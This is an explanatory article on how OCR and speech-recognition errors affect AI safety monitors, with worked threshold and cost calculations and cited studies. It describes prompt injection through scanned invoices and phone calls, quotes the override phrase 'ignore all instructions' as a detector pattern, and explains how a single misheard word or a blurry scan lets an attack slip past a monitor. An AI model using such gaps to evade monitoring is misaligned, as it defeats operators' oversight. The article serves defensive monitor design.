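# Should an AI monitor become more or less suspicious of noisy transcribed inputs?

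## What does a monitor see when speech or images are turned into text?

An AI monitor is a classifier or a language model that reads an input and decides whether to allow it, block it or send it to a person for review. Companies put monitors in front of chatbots, customer-service lines and AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as paying a bill. Most monitors read text, but much of that text began as an image or a recording, such as a scanned letter or a voicemail. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns images into text and speech recognition does the same for recordings, and the transcripts they produce contain mistakes.

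Transcription errors make text look odd, and a monitor that treats oddness as a warning sign will stop many innocent people with bad phone lines. But if the monitor makes allowances for garbled text, attackers have a reason to send blurry scans. Whether it should become more or less suspicious of transcripts depends on what the errors look like, how common attacks are and who can send which kinds of input.

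### An invoice and a phone call

A supplier prints an invoice, photographs it with a phone and emails the picture to a customer that uses an AI agent for its bookkeeping. OCR software converts the picture into text. Before the agent acts on that text, the monitor reads it and gives it a score, which is higher the more the text resembles an attack. The monitor flags any input that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. The operator also chooses what happens after a flag. For example, the system may block the invoice or hold it until a clerk has looked at the original.

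OpenAI's documentation page *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a simple monitor of this kind. A language model checks the actions an agent proposes and the data its tools return, which could include OCR text. It outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that something is out of line with what the user wanted, and the sample configuration sets the threshold at 0.7. A confidence of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of an attack only if the model is well calibrated.

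The OCR step can change the invoice before any of this happens. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark on forms and receipts, lists OCR errors such as substituted characters, fragmented words, corrupted numbers and text in the wrong order. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), one model read a clean image of a bill of lading and changed the total from USD 426,370 to USD 420,370. The wrong figure doesn't look suspicious on its own, but the model copied the same amount correctly where the document spelled it out in words.

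The phone call is handled similarly, one turn at a time. *Realtime API Guardrails* describes the process for LiteLLM, software that sits between an application and the language models it uses. When a speech detector registers the end of the caller's turn, Whisper (OpenAI's speech recogniser) transcribes it, and LiteLLM checks the transcript before the model may answer. If the transcript fails the check, LiteLLM cancels the reply and the caller hears a spoken warning. The example uses a crude check that looks for fixed phrases such as "ignore all instructions". Its score is effectively yes or no, and a single misheard word is enough to make it miss a phrase.

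LiteLLM forwards the audio to OpenAI unchanged, and a voice model of this kind works from that audio. The monitor works from a transcript, so when the transcript is wrong, it checks words that nobody said.

Monitors on channels like these mostly look for prompt injection and harmful speech. Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model will read, to make the model act against its user or operator. On the invoice, this could be an instruction in pale grey type to send the money to a different account. On the phone, the caller can say the instruction aloud. Harmful speech covers threats, harassment, hatred and incitement, which harm the people who hear or read them. The difference matters for transcripts because an injection has to work on a machine, often through the same faulty text that the monitor reads, while a threat over the phone harms the listener even if the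 recogniser gets the words wrong.

### Counting the errors

A substitution puts a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion leaves a word out, and an insertion adds a word that nobody said. To count them, one lines up the transcript with the correct text, using the fewest possible edits. The word error rate is then

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the correct text.

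A caller says "Pay the full amount to the new account today", and the recogniser writes "Pay full amount to the new a count Tuesday". It has deleted "the", inserted "a", and substituted "count" for "account" and "Tuesday" for "today". The word error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words spoken, here 4 / 9, or 44%. The character error rate applies the same formula to characters and is 8 / 44, or 18%, counting spaces and ignoring capitals. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) explains that the word rate is often higher because one wrong character can make a whole word wrong. Both rates can exceed 100%. A recogniser that writes "yes it is" for "yes" has made two errors in a one-word text, a word error rate of 200%.

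Both formulas count a trivial error and a serious one equally. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, compare an OCR system that writes "strategicallv" for "strategically" with one that reads the name of an agency, AGFD, as ACFD. Each gets one character wrong. Any reader can correct the first error, but the second changes the agency's name without any sign of an error.

Speech has the same problem. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 speech recognisers on 300 workplace recordings full of identifiers, file paths and commands. A system's word error rate was a poor guide to whether it got those critical items right, and even the best system recovered all of them in only 68.7% of the recordings. Word error rate is therefore a weak basis for predicting what a monitor will miss, since that depends on whether the errors fall on the harmful words.

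### How many errors are typical?

On good recordings, the best current speech recognisers get around one English word in twenty wrong. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks 86 systems on recordings including audiobooks, meetings, talks and earnings calls. Its error rates exclude punctuation and fillers such as "um", so the text a monitor receives is somewhat messier than those rates indicate.

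Many real channels are worse. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven speech recognisers in October and November 2026. One test used 100 English sentences, first as clean recordings and then as recorded by a distant microphone in a quiet room, with a television on, and with several people talking. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) tested recognisers on call-centre recordings in Saudi and Gulf Arabic, which combine telephone sound with difficult dialects. For OCR, *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) measured errors on clean printed text in the script used for Hindi, and *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) measured them on scans of historical documents from Uruguay.

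| Material and condition | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Speech, word error rate** | | |
| Short English clips, best system's average | 5.42% | Srivastav and colleagues |
| English recordings over 30 seconds, best system's average | 7.32% | Srivastav and colleagues |
| English sentences, clean | 2.1–4.6% | Mansoor and colleagues |
| The same, distant microphone, quiet room | 4.2–11.9% | Mansoor and colleagues |
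| The same, distant microphone, television on | 10.3–50.4% | Mansoor and colleagues |
| The same, distant microphone, several people talking | 38.7–94.9% | Mansoor and colleagues |
| Arabic call-centre recordings, three systems | 37.6–47.2% | *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* |
| **OCR, character error rate** | | |
| Clean printed Devanagari | 0.78% (Claude Opus 4.7), 3.58% (DeepSeek-OCR) | *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* |
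| Historical scans, mean over documents | 8.87% (Surya), 20.92% (Tesseract) | *When Low CER is Not Enough* |

The differences between recognisers matter more than any single error rate. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had nearly equal error rates on quiet English dictation, at 7.4% and 7.3%. When 107 people whispered a familiar passage, the rates were 25.0% and 2.1%. OCR systems also differ in how they handle noise. Blur raised DeepSeek-OCR's error rate on the Devanagari text from 3.58% to 111.8% but hardly affected EasyOCR, an older program. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* recommends reporting the median too, because a few disastrous pages can produce an average like that. An operator therefore can't set a threshold for noisy phone calls without knowing which recogniser transcribed them.

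Invoices fall somewhere in the middle. The OCR model TrOCR gets about 96% of words right on a standard set of scanned receipts, according to *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026), which takes the figure from earlier work. Photographs are harder to read. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* tested 58 models on three versions of the same 1,475 pages, which included invoices. Simulated damage lowered scores by an average of 3.34 points out of 100, while real degradation, mostly from phone photographs and pictures of screens, lowered them by 11.61. Artificial noise alone is therefore probably too easy a test for a monitor.

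The noise also varies in how visible it is. Some errors are easy to spot. In *MultiOCR-QA*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) show OCR of an old German text with "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister" (mayor) and "undvon" for "und von". Errors from newer systems are harder to spot. In the comparisons that Nguyen and Zang could make, a general vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) tended to produce wrong words that were real words, while a classical OCR program produced non-words.

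Speech recognisers can also produce errors that read smoothly. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, give the example of "The train from Boston is leaving on time" turning into "The train to Austin is leading again", which has five errors in eight words but is still more or less a sentence. Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *REMORA*, added increasing noise to clean speech and saw one recogniser's word error rate rise from 5.70% to 10.58%. Deletions stayed below 0.3% throughout, so the transcripts contained more wrong words but few missing ones. With several people talking in the background, by contrast, most of the systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested mainly left words out. Those errors are no easier to notice, since a missing ending leaves no gap in the text. In both cases, a monitor that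 receives only the transcript may be unable to tell that it is bad.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

A monitor's detection rate on a channel is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are attacks, which depends on the traffic and not on the monitor.

Consider an invented monitor for typed text. Its scores for benign inputs follow a bell curve around 0, its scores for attacks follow one around 3, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 2.33, the monitor flags 75% of attacks and 1% of benign inputs. Suppose 0.5% of inputs are attacks. Out of 100,000 inputs:

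| | Attacks | Benign inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 375 | 995 | 1,370 |
| Not flagged | 125 | 98,505 | 98,630 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged inputs are attacks, even though the false-alarm rate is just 1%. Benign inputs are so common that 1% of them outnumber all the attacks.

A much better detector has the same problem. The default model in OpenAI's monitor catches 98.6% of the bad cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Half of the 1,000 synthetic agent conversations in the test set are bad, so at those rates about 493 flags would be right and 5 wrong. On the 100,000 inputs above, the same detector would raise 493 correct flags and 995 false ones, so an operator who relies only on the test-set result will hire too few reviewers.

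### Noise, trust and access

A channel is the route by which text reaches the monitor, such as typing, OCR of a scan, or speech recognition of a call. An input's provenance is what the operator knows about where it came from, including its channel, its sender and how it was processed. Operators who set rules by provenance can easily confuse how noisy a channel is with how much they trust the sender or whether an attacker can write to the channel.

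Noise depends on equipment and conditions. A company that scans its own ledgers from the 1970s may get terrible text from a harmless source. A website's contact form delivers perfect text from strangers, so trust should be low despite the lack of noise. Access is a separate matter, because other people may be able to send text through a trusted sender's channel. Someone who takes over the mailbox of an honest, long-standing supplier can send an invoice from it, and an honest colleague can forward a stranger's scanned letter that contains an injection.

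Using noise as a proxy for the other two would be a mistake. The old ledgers and a blurry invoice from an unknown firm could have the same character error rate, but only the invoice gives an attacker an opportunity.

### What "more suspicious" can mean

In the simplest sense, making a monitor more suspicious means lowering its threshold so that it flags on weaker evidence. If the invented monitor's threshold drops from 2.33 to 2.00, it catches 421 of the 500 attacks instead of 375, but false alarms rise from 995 to 2,264. Making a monitor less suspicious means raising the threshold so that it flags only on stronger evidence.

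People also say they are suspicious of a channel when they think attacks are common there, meaning that they assign a higher prior probability of attack before anyone has read the input. Suppose the operator learns that 2% of inputs on the channel are attacks, not 0.5%. With the threshold still at 2.33, the monitor flags the same texts as before, but a flagged text now has a 60% chance of being an attack instead of 27%. This is a good reason to consider lowering the threshold, but an operator can hold the belief and still leave the threshold alone if false alarms do enough harm.

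In the third sense, an operator can limit the actions a text can trigger, whatever its score. The agent may read the scanned invoice, file it and answer questions about it, but a person has to confirm any payment to a new account. Similarly, a caller can hear the opening hours without further checks but cannot change a password by voice alone.

An operator can loosen one of these settings while tightening another. For example, it might raise the threshold for flagging scans, to spare honest suppliers with bad cameras, but also stop any scan from triggering a payment by itself.

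## What do transcription errors do to detection?

Transcription errors can hide an attack from a monitor, and they can also make an innocent message look like an attack. Both happen if the invented monitor reads transcripts of phone calls instead of typed messages, with its threshold still at 2.33. Errors remove some of the wording that gave attacks high scores, so the average attack score falls from 3 to 2. They also add strange wording to benign calls, which raises the average benign score from 0 to 0.5. The standard deviation rises to 1.2 in both groups. The monitor now catches 39% of attacks instead of 75%, and its false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. Among 100,000 inputs that include 500 attacks, it catches 196 attacks and raises about 6,400 false alarms.

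Those numbers are made up, and a real monitor may get much worse in one direction while barely changing in the other. The direction depends on the recogniser as much as on the monitor.

### Errors on the words that matter

A monitor misses an attack when transcription errors fall on the words that reveal it. In hate speech, errors fall on those words more often than chance would suggest. In *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection*, An, Lee and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers read out 300 short texts, some hateful and some ordinary, in quiet rooms. Whisper large-v2, by now an old model, had a word error rate of 17.5% overall but 30.3% on the words that annotators had marked as making a text hateful. When a computer voice read the same texts, the rates were 8.5% and 18.3%. One ethnic slur was transcribed as "cake".

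Transcription errors cause fewer misses when more words reveal the harm. If only one word reveals it and the recogniser gets that word wrong 30% of the time, the monitor loses the evidence in 30% of cases. If there are three such words and any one would be enough for detection, the chance of losing all three is 0.3³, or about 3%, assuming the errors are independent. They usually aren't, because a bad stretch of audio can ruin a whole sentence, so the real figure would be higher.

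Redundancy of this kind may explain why a text classifier in the same study, trained on correct text, was slightly more accurate on human voices (77%) than on the computer voice (75%), even though word errors were about twice as common with human voices. The classifier was worse at locating the hateful words in the human recordings. The overlap between the stretches it picked out and the true ones was 14%, compared with 19% for the computer voice. An and colleagues did not run the classifier on the correct text of the recordings, so the number of misses caused by transcription errors is unknown.

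Speech recognisers sometimes make fewer errors on the words that matter for detection than on other words. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied software that checks people's descriptions of a picture of a boy stealing from a cookie jar for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Their recogniser's word error rate was 33.9% overall but 14.3% on keywords such as "cookie" and "jar". They had adapted it with 59 hours of similar recordings, so its training data included those words many times. Slurs and the wording of attacks are probably much rarer in recognisers' training recordings.

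Both studies are from 2024, and recognisers have improved since, but their accuracy is still uneven, as Baumgartner and colleagues found with identifiers and commands. Misses are therefore the main worry where an attack depends on one or two words to which the recogniser assigns a low probability. Misses should also be more common where the recogniser tends to drop words, for example when several people are talking.

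### Words nobody said

Some recognisers also write whole sentences that nobody said, which researchers call hallucinations. Whisper has one part that encodes the audio and another, essentially a language model, that writes text to match it. When the audio contains little speech, the language model still generates likely text.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements, made in 2023. OpenAI's Whisper service transcribed 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews, and 187 of the transcripts (1.4%) contained invented passages. Of the transcripts with invented passages, 38% contained something harmful, and 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or demeaning stereotypes. In one case, Whisper correctly transcribed a speaker's description of a boy who was about to take an umbrella, then added a passage about a "terror knife" and someone who "killed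 a number of people". Other transcripts ended with made-up web addresses, which a monitor looking for phishing might well flag.

Even a 1.4% rate of invented passages matters, because attacks are rare too. If 19% of the invented passages are violent, sexual or demeaning, about 0.27% of recordings contain one. In the running example, that is roughly 265 of the 99,500 benign inputs, compared with 500 real attacks. Whisper invented passages in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in 1.2% of the others. Speakers with aphasia pause for longer, and long pauses make invented passages more likely.

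OpenAI seems to have fixed much of this within months. When Koenecke and colleagues tried the 187 recordings again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They also tried services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others on the same recordings and found no invented text. A later audit, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), used transcripts from October 2023 and likewise found invented passages only in Whisper's output, in at least 0.9% of recordings. Background noise and pauses made them more likely.

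Newer recognisers invent text too, as Whisper does. In *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people listen to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and mark the text invented by seven recognisers, three of them from Nvidia. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. The rates would be far lower on ordinary calls, because the researchers picked the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three recognisers from other developers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two language models that take speech directly. They seldom invented content on recordings from the European Parliament, but the rate reached 20% on CALLHOME, a noisier collection of phone conversations.

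Most of this text would not make a monitor suspicious. In the earnings calls, ten stock phrases per recogniser, including "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of the inventions on average. But even for the recognisers with the mildest inventions, a language model rated more than a quarter as severe, meaning that they changed or contradicted what the speaker had said. Invented text also doesn't look odd. Barański and colleagues tried to detect it with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, and did only a little better than chance.

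None of these studies ran a monitor on the invented passages, so nobody knows how many false alarms they cause. The risk is probably greatest on channels with long silences, hold music or background noise. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives the newest figures for Whisper on such audio. The table compares Whisper large-v3 with a version that the developer Mesolitica trained on Malay speech and on recordings without speech, so that it would learn to output no text when there is no speech.

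| What the recogniser did | Whisper large-v3 | Mesolitica's version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote words for silence (42 clips) | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words for music (600 clips) | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words for other sounds (1,168 clips) | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Recovered phrases that someone really said | 69.8% | 41.1% |

In the last row, Mesolitica's version invents much less but loses more real speech, so an operator who switches to it to reduce false alarms may get more misses. The trade-off isn't inevitable. Zolkepli trained Whisper on recordings without speech and on recordings in which a voice actually says the phrases that Whisper often invents. The best resulting model produced words for only 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

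Rates also depend heavily on the test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech, far below most of the figures in the table. Zolkepli also searched collections of recordings for clips with obvious failures, such as words where a voice detector found no speech. These made up 54.7% of a collection of YouTube clips with heavy background noise, 2.9% of recorded meetings, 0.4% of earnings calls and 0.01% of carefully prepared readings. An operator who tests a phone monitor on clean readings will therefore see almost none of these failures.

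Researchers who work with real phone calls already take precautions against transcription errors. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of spam and fraud calls, transcribed its recordings with Whisper. In US calls that were less than 25% speech, the most common word was "thank", which the paper attributes largely to Whisper adding "thank you" when nobody said it. The study excluded all such calls from its analysis.

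### The same score can hide opposite mistakes

Researchers have studied OCR-style errors less. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) built a test of 900 Polish texts, 700 unsafe and 200 safe, most of them answers from language models. They then made a damaged copy of each text with between 1 and 20 random changes, including keyboard typos, missing accents, typical OCR confusions, and swapped, deleted or inserted characters. A monitor should treat "How to make a bom6" the same as the correctly spelled version.

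They scored each monitor with F1, which combines both kinds of mistake in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of unsafe texts that the monitor flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising unsafe and safe texts. The first six models had no extra training. HerBERT is a small Polish language model that the researchers trained for the task.

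| Monitor | Clean text | Damaged text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.810 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.690 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| HerBERT | 0.927 | 0.913 |

GPT-4.1 did far worse on damaged text than on clean text, while HerBERT, a much smaller model, hardly changed. Size alone therefore doesn't protect a model against damaged text. A version of HerBERT trained on two additional datasets scored slightly higher than the original on clean text (0.935) but lower on damaged text (0.879).

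The scores don't show whether GPT-4.1 began to miss unsafe texts or to flag safe ones. Misses and false alarms enter the formula as a sum, so very different monitors can get the same result. Here are two invented ones on a test of the same size:

| | Unsafe texts flagged | Safe texts flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpy monitor | 680 of 700 (97%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 0.559 |
| Sleepy monitor | 322 of 700 (46%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0.559 |

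A monitor that flags too much damaged text and one that flags too little can both match GPT-4.1's F1 score on that text. The first monitor's operator would want to raise the threshold for such text, and the second's would want to lower it, but neither can tell from F1 alone which change is needed. F1 can also make a useless monitor look competent. A program that flags every text in PL-Guard gets 0.438, slightly above the 0.437 that GPT-4.1-nano scored on clean text when its instructions included one example per category.

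PL-Guard's damage is also artificial, and random typos don't reproduce a missing line or a wrong but plausible amount.

Kang and colleagues' dementia study reports both kinds of mistake. They trained a classifier on manual transcripts, then tested it on both manual and speech recogniser's transcripts of the same 48 people, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease.

| Transcript | Patients flagged | Patients missed | Healthy people flagged | Healthy people cleared | Accuracy |
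|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 20 | 4 | 2 | 22 | 88% |
| Speech recogniser | 23 | 1 | 5 | 19 | 88% |

The recogniser got about a third of the words wrong, but the classifier's accuracy stayed the same. The classifier flagged three more healthy people and missed three fewer patients, though with only 48 people this shift could be due to chance.

If the pattern is real, it would be a bad trade-off for most monitors. The test had as many patients as healthy people, so the extra detections and extra false alarms cancelled out in the accuracy figure, and an operator who saw only that figure would expect no change. But on a channel where 0.5% of 100,000 inputs are attacks, the same rates would mean about 60 more attacks caught and 12,400 more false alarms.

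### When damaged text looks suspicious

Alzheimer's disease affects language, so patients' descriptions tend to have gaps and mention fewer of the things in the picture. A recogniser that drops or replaces words can make a healthy person's description look similar, which plausibly explains the extra false alarms in the dementia study. Kang and colleagues tested this by removing or replacing words in the manual transcripts. The more content words they changed, the closer the classifier's output moved to an Alzheimer's classification. False alarms should therefore increase fastest when a monitor is designed to detect something that resembles damaged text.

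Language models may have the same tendency for a different reason. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee et al., 2026) tested four models as judges of social bias. Each model read a passage about two people and a question such as "Who lacked the stamina?", then decided whether the passage pointed to one of them or to neither. Picking a person counted as a verdict of bias. The researchers added typos to about 30% of the words in 3,822 passages and counted how often the verdict changed.

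| Judge | Neutral verdict became biased | Biased verdict became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B (2026) | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 30 | 24 |

Llama changed about 11% of its neutral verdicts and almost none of its biased ones. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole passage to call it neutral but can pick a person from a single surviving fragment. The same could well be true of a monitor deciding whether a message is benign. However, Ryu and colleagues measured only whether verdicts changed, not whether the original verdicts were right.

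The newest models hardly had the problem. GPT-5.4's changes went almost equally in both directions. With typos, slang and missing punctuation combined, slightly more of them went towards neutral (38 against 28), a difference that could be chance. Typos should therefore cause mostly false alarms in an old, small monitor and few mistakes of either kind in a current model.

That reassurance applies to typos, which leave most words recognisable. The noise in this experiment did not come from OCR or speech recognition. When a recogniser outputs "cake" in place of a slur, the sentence contains no clue to the original word, and even a better language model can only guess. As recognisers produce fewer non-words and more plausible wrong words, stronger monitors will help less.

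### False alarms that a perfect transcript would not fix

Some false alarms on transcripts are not caused by transcription errors. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) checked the transcripts of 1,954 English and Spanish recordings by ear and corrected the 21% that were wrong. They then ran three text classifiers, one of them a simple word list, on the original and corrected versions. The corrections raised F1 but barely changed the false-alarm rate on recordings that mentioned a social group, such as women or Muslims.

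Text classifiers have long been prone to treating the name of a frequently abused group as a sign of abuse, because so much online abuse contains those names. Someone who says in a voicemail that she is a Muslim may set off the monitor even if the speech recogniser gets every word right, and the same could happen if she typed it.

An operator can easily check whether false alarms come from the transcription by having people correct a sample of transcripts and running the monitor again. The false alarms that disappear came from transcription errors, and the rest came from the monitor itself. Raising the threshold only for transcripts would reduce the monitor's own false alarms on phone calls but not on typed messages, and it would make the monitor miss more attacks by phone.

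The two causes can also combine. Under mixed noise, the four judges that Ryu and colleagues tested produced 102 new verdicts of bias on passages about religion and 101 on disability, but only 39 on gender. Most of these verdicts came from the weaker judges. Noise may therefore worsen an old monitor's bias against certain subjects, even if correcting the transcripts would not remove that bias.

### Doubling the harm with less than one extra error per hundred words

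Transcription errors can do far more harm than the word error rate indicates, as a study of medical notes shows. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise at several levels to 272 recordings of simulated consultations between doctors and patients. Whisper large-v3 transcribed each version, and a large language model, Qwen3-235B, turned the transcript into notes with an urgency rating and warning flags, so the system was monitoring as well as taking notes. GPT-5.2 compared the notes with a reference that physicians had checked, and counted them as unsafe if they contained an error that could put the patient at risk.

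| Recording | Word error rate | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 16.54% | 13.60% |
| Steady noise, 15 decibels quieter than the speech | 17.25% | 27.21% |
| Steady noise, 10 decibels quieter | 18.02% | 25.74% |
| Steady noise, 5 decibels quieter | 20.63% | 40.44% |
| Other people's speech, 5 decibels quieter | 54.68% | 91.54% |

The mildest noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but doubled the share of unsafe notes. Going from 15 to 10 decibels added more word errors without making the notes any less safe. Very bad transcripts did produce very bad notes, so the word error rate is of some use, but small differences in it are a poor guide to how safe the notes are.

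Jiang and colleagues give examples of how a single word error can push the result either way. In one, a patient says "I don't see that larger circular rash", the recogniser drops "don't", and the notes record a rash, which is a false alarm. In another, a patient has had intense pain for two hours, but the recogniser changes this to two days, so an emergency looks less urgent.

Transcription errors seem to have caused false alarms more often than misses. When background speech was 15 decibels quieter than the conversation, 75% of the consultations gained at least one critical warning that wasn't in the reference, while the urgency rating newly fell too low in only 2%. The comparison is uneven because each set of notes can contain many warnings but only one urgency rating. Even the mildest steady noise added a false critical warning in 44% of consultations. An operator who set thresholds by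 word error rate would have treated those recordings almost the same as the clean ones.

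## How should the threshold move if nobody is exploiting the noise?

In the simplest case, the noise is an accident. Callers have bad lines, suppliers have bad cameras, and the few attackers among them send what they would have sent anyway. The best threshold then depends on costs and probabilities, and the invented monitor's operator should raise it for transcripts from 2.33 to 3.63. At 3.63 the monitor catches only 9% of attacks by phone, but any other threshold would cost the operator more.

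### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A false alarm costs something, such as a clerk's time or an annoyed customer, and so does an attack that gets through. If the operator allows an input, the expected cost is the cost of a miss times the probability that the input is an attack. If the operator flags it, the expected cost is the cost of a false alarm times the probability that it is benign. Flagging is cheaper when

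$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{input})}{P(\text{benign} \mid \text{input})} > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the left-hand side equals the likelihood ratio times π / (1 − π), where π is the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed evidence is if the input is an attack than if it is benign. Rearranging gives the rule that minimises expected cost, which is to flag when

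$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

In the running example, a miss is 16.7 times as bad as a false alarm and 0.5% of inputs are attacks. The right-hand side is therefore (1 / 16.7) × (0.995 / 0.005), or 11.9. An input with that ratio has a 5.6% chance of being an attack, so the monitor should flag many inputs that are probably innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

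Transcription errors change neither the costs nor the base rate, so the required ratio stays at 11.9. They do change which score corresponds to it. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at score s is

$$\ln \text{LR}(s) = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(s - \frac{\mu_0 + \mu_1}{2}\right)$$

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores of benign inputs and attacks. For typed text this is 3(s − 1.5), which reaches ln 11.9 = 2.48 at a score of 2.33. For transcripts it is 1.04(s − 1.25), which reaches 2.48 only at 3.63.

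At the old threshold of 2.33, a transcript's likelihood ratio is 3.1. An operator who leaves the threshold there makes the monitor more suspicious without meaning to, because it now flags transcripts on evidence about a quarter as strong as before. Raising the threshold to 3.63 restores the original standard of evidence.

NIST (2024), the US standards agency, used the same rule to evaluate speaker recognition, the task of deciding whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. Each system had to output the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which NIST compared with the logarithm of the right-hand side above. NIST treated both mistakes as equally bad and used base rates of 1% and 0.5%, so the required ratios were 99 and 199. It applied the same thresholds to recordings from phone calls and videos, so a system had to allow for a bad phone line when it calculated the ratio. Most monitors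 output a raw score instead, so the operator has to make that allowance by moving the threshold.

### What each threshold costs

The table compares several policies on 100,000 inputs, of which 500 are attacks. In the cost column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 16.7.

| Policy | Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
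| Typed text | 2.33 | 375 (75%) | 995 (1%) | 27% | 3,080 |
| Transcripts, threshold unchanged | 2.33 | 196 (39%) | 6,370 (6.4%) | 3% | 11,440 |
| Transcripts, false alarms held at 1% | 3.29 | 70 (14%) | 995 (1%) | 7% | 8,170 |
| Transcripts, detection held at 75% | 1.19 | 375 (75%) | 28,100 (28%) | 1.3% | 30,200 |
| Transcripts, lowest cost | 3.63 | 44 (9%) | 454 (0.5%) | 9% | 8,070 |
| No monitor | none | 0 | 0 | none | 8,350 |

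If the threshold stays the same, using the monitor on transcribed input is worse than having no monitor. It flags 39% of attacks and 6.4% of benign calls, a ratio of about 6, but the rule requires a ratio of at least 11.9. On typed text, the ratio is 75.

Dividing a yes-or-no monitor's detection rate by its false-alarm rate is a quick way to check whether its flags are worth acting on, and some monitors fail this check even on clean text. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of benign cases, a ratio of 9.4. On prompt injections from AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, it caught 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of benign cases, a ratio of 5.4. An operator with the running example's costs and base rate would lose money by acting on the flags at either ratio.

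A better monitor can tolerate more noise. In *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors on AI agents that go rogue, a language-model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, a ratio of 17. A monitor that matched fixed patterns caught 86% but wrongly flagged 78%, a ratio of 1.1. Rogue cases made up 8.1% of the test. The judge's flags were right 60% of the time and the pattern matcher's 8.9%, so a flag from the pattern matcher hardly changed the odds that a case was rogue.

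Even the best threshold for transcripts saves only 3% of the losses attacks would cause with no monitor, compared with 63% on typed text. Moving the threshold stops the monitor from doing harm on the phone channel, but it can't make the monitor good at catching attacks there.

### Holding one error rate fixed

Many operators can't say how many annoyed callers they would accept to prevent one successful fraud. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) offers a way to choose a rule without deciding how bad each mistake is. The investigator fixes how often the rule may reject a true hypothesis, for example once in a hundred times, then looks for the rule that most often rejects the hypothesis when it is false. For a monitor, the hypothesis is that the input is benign, so the operator fixes the false-alarm rate and chooses the rule that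 catches the most attacks at that rate.

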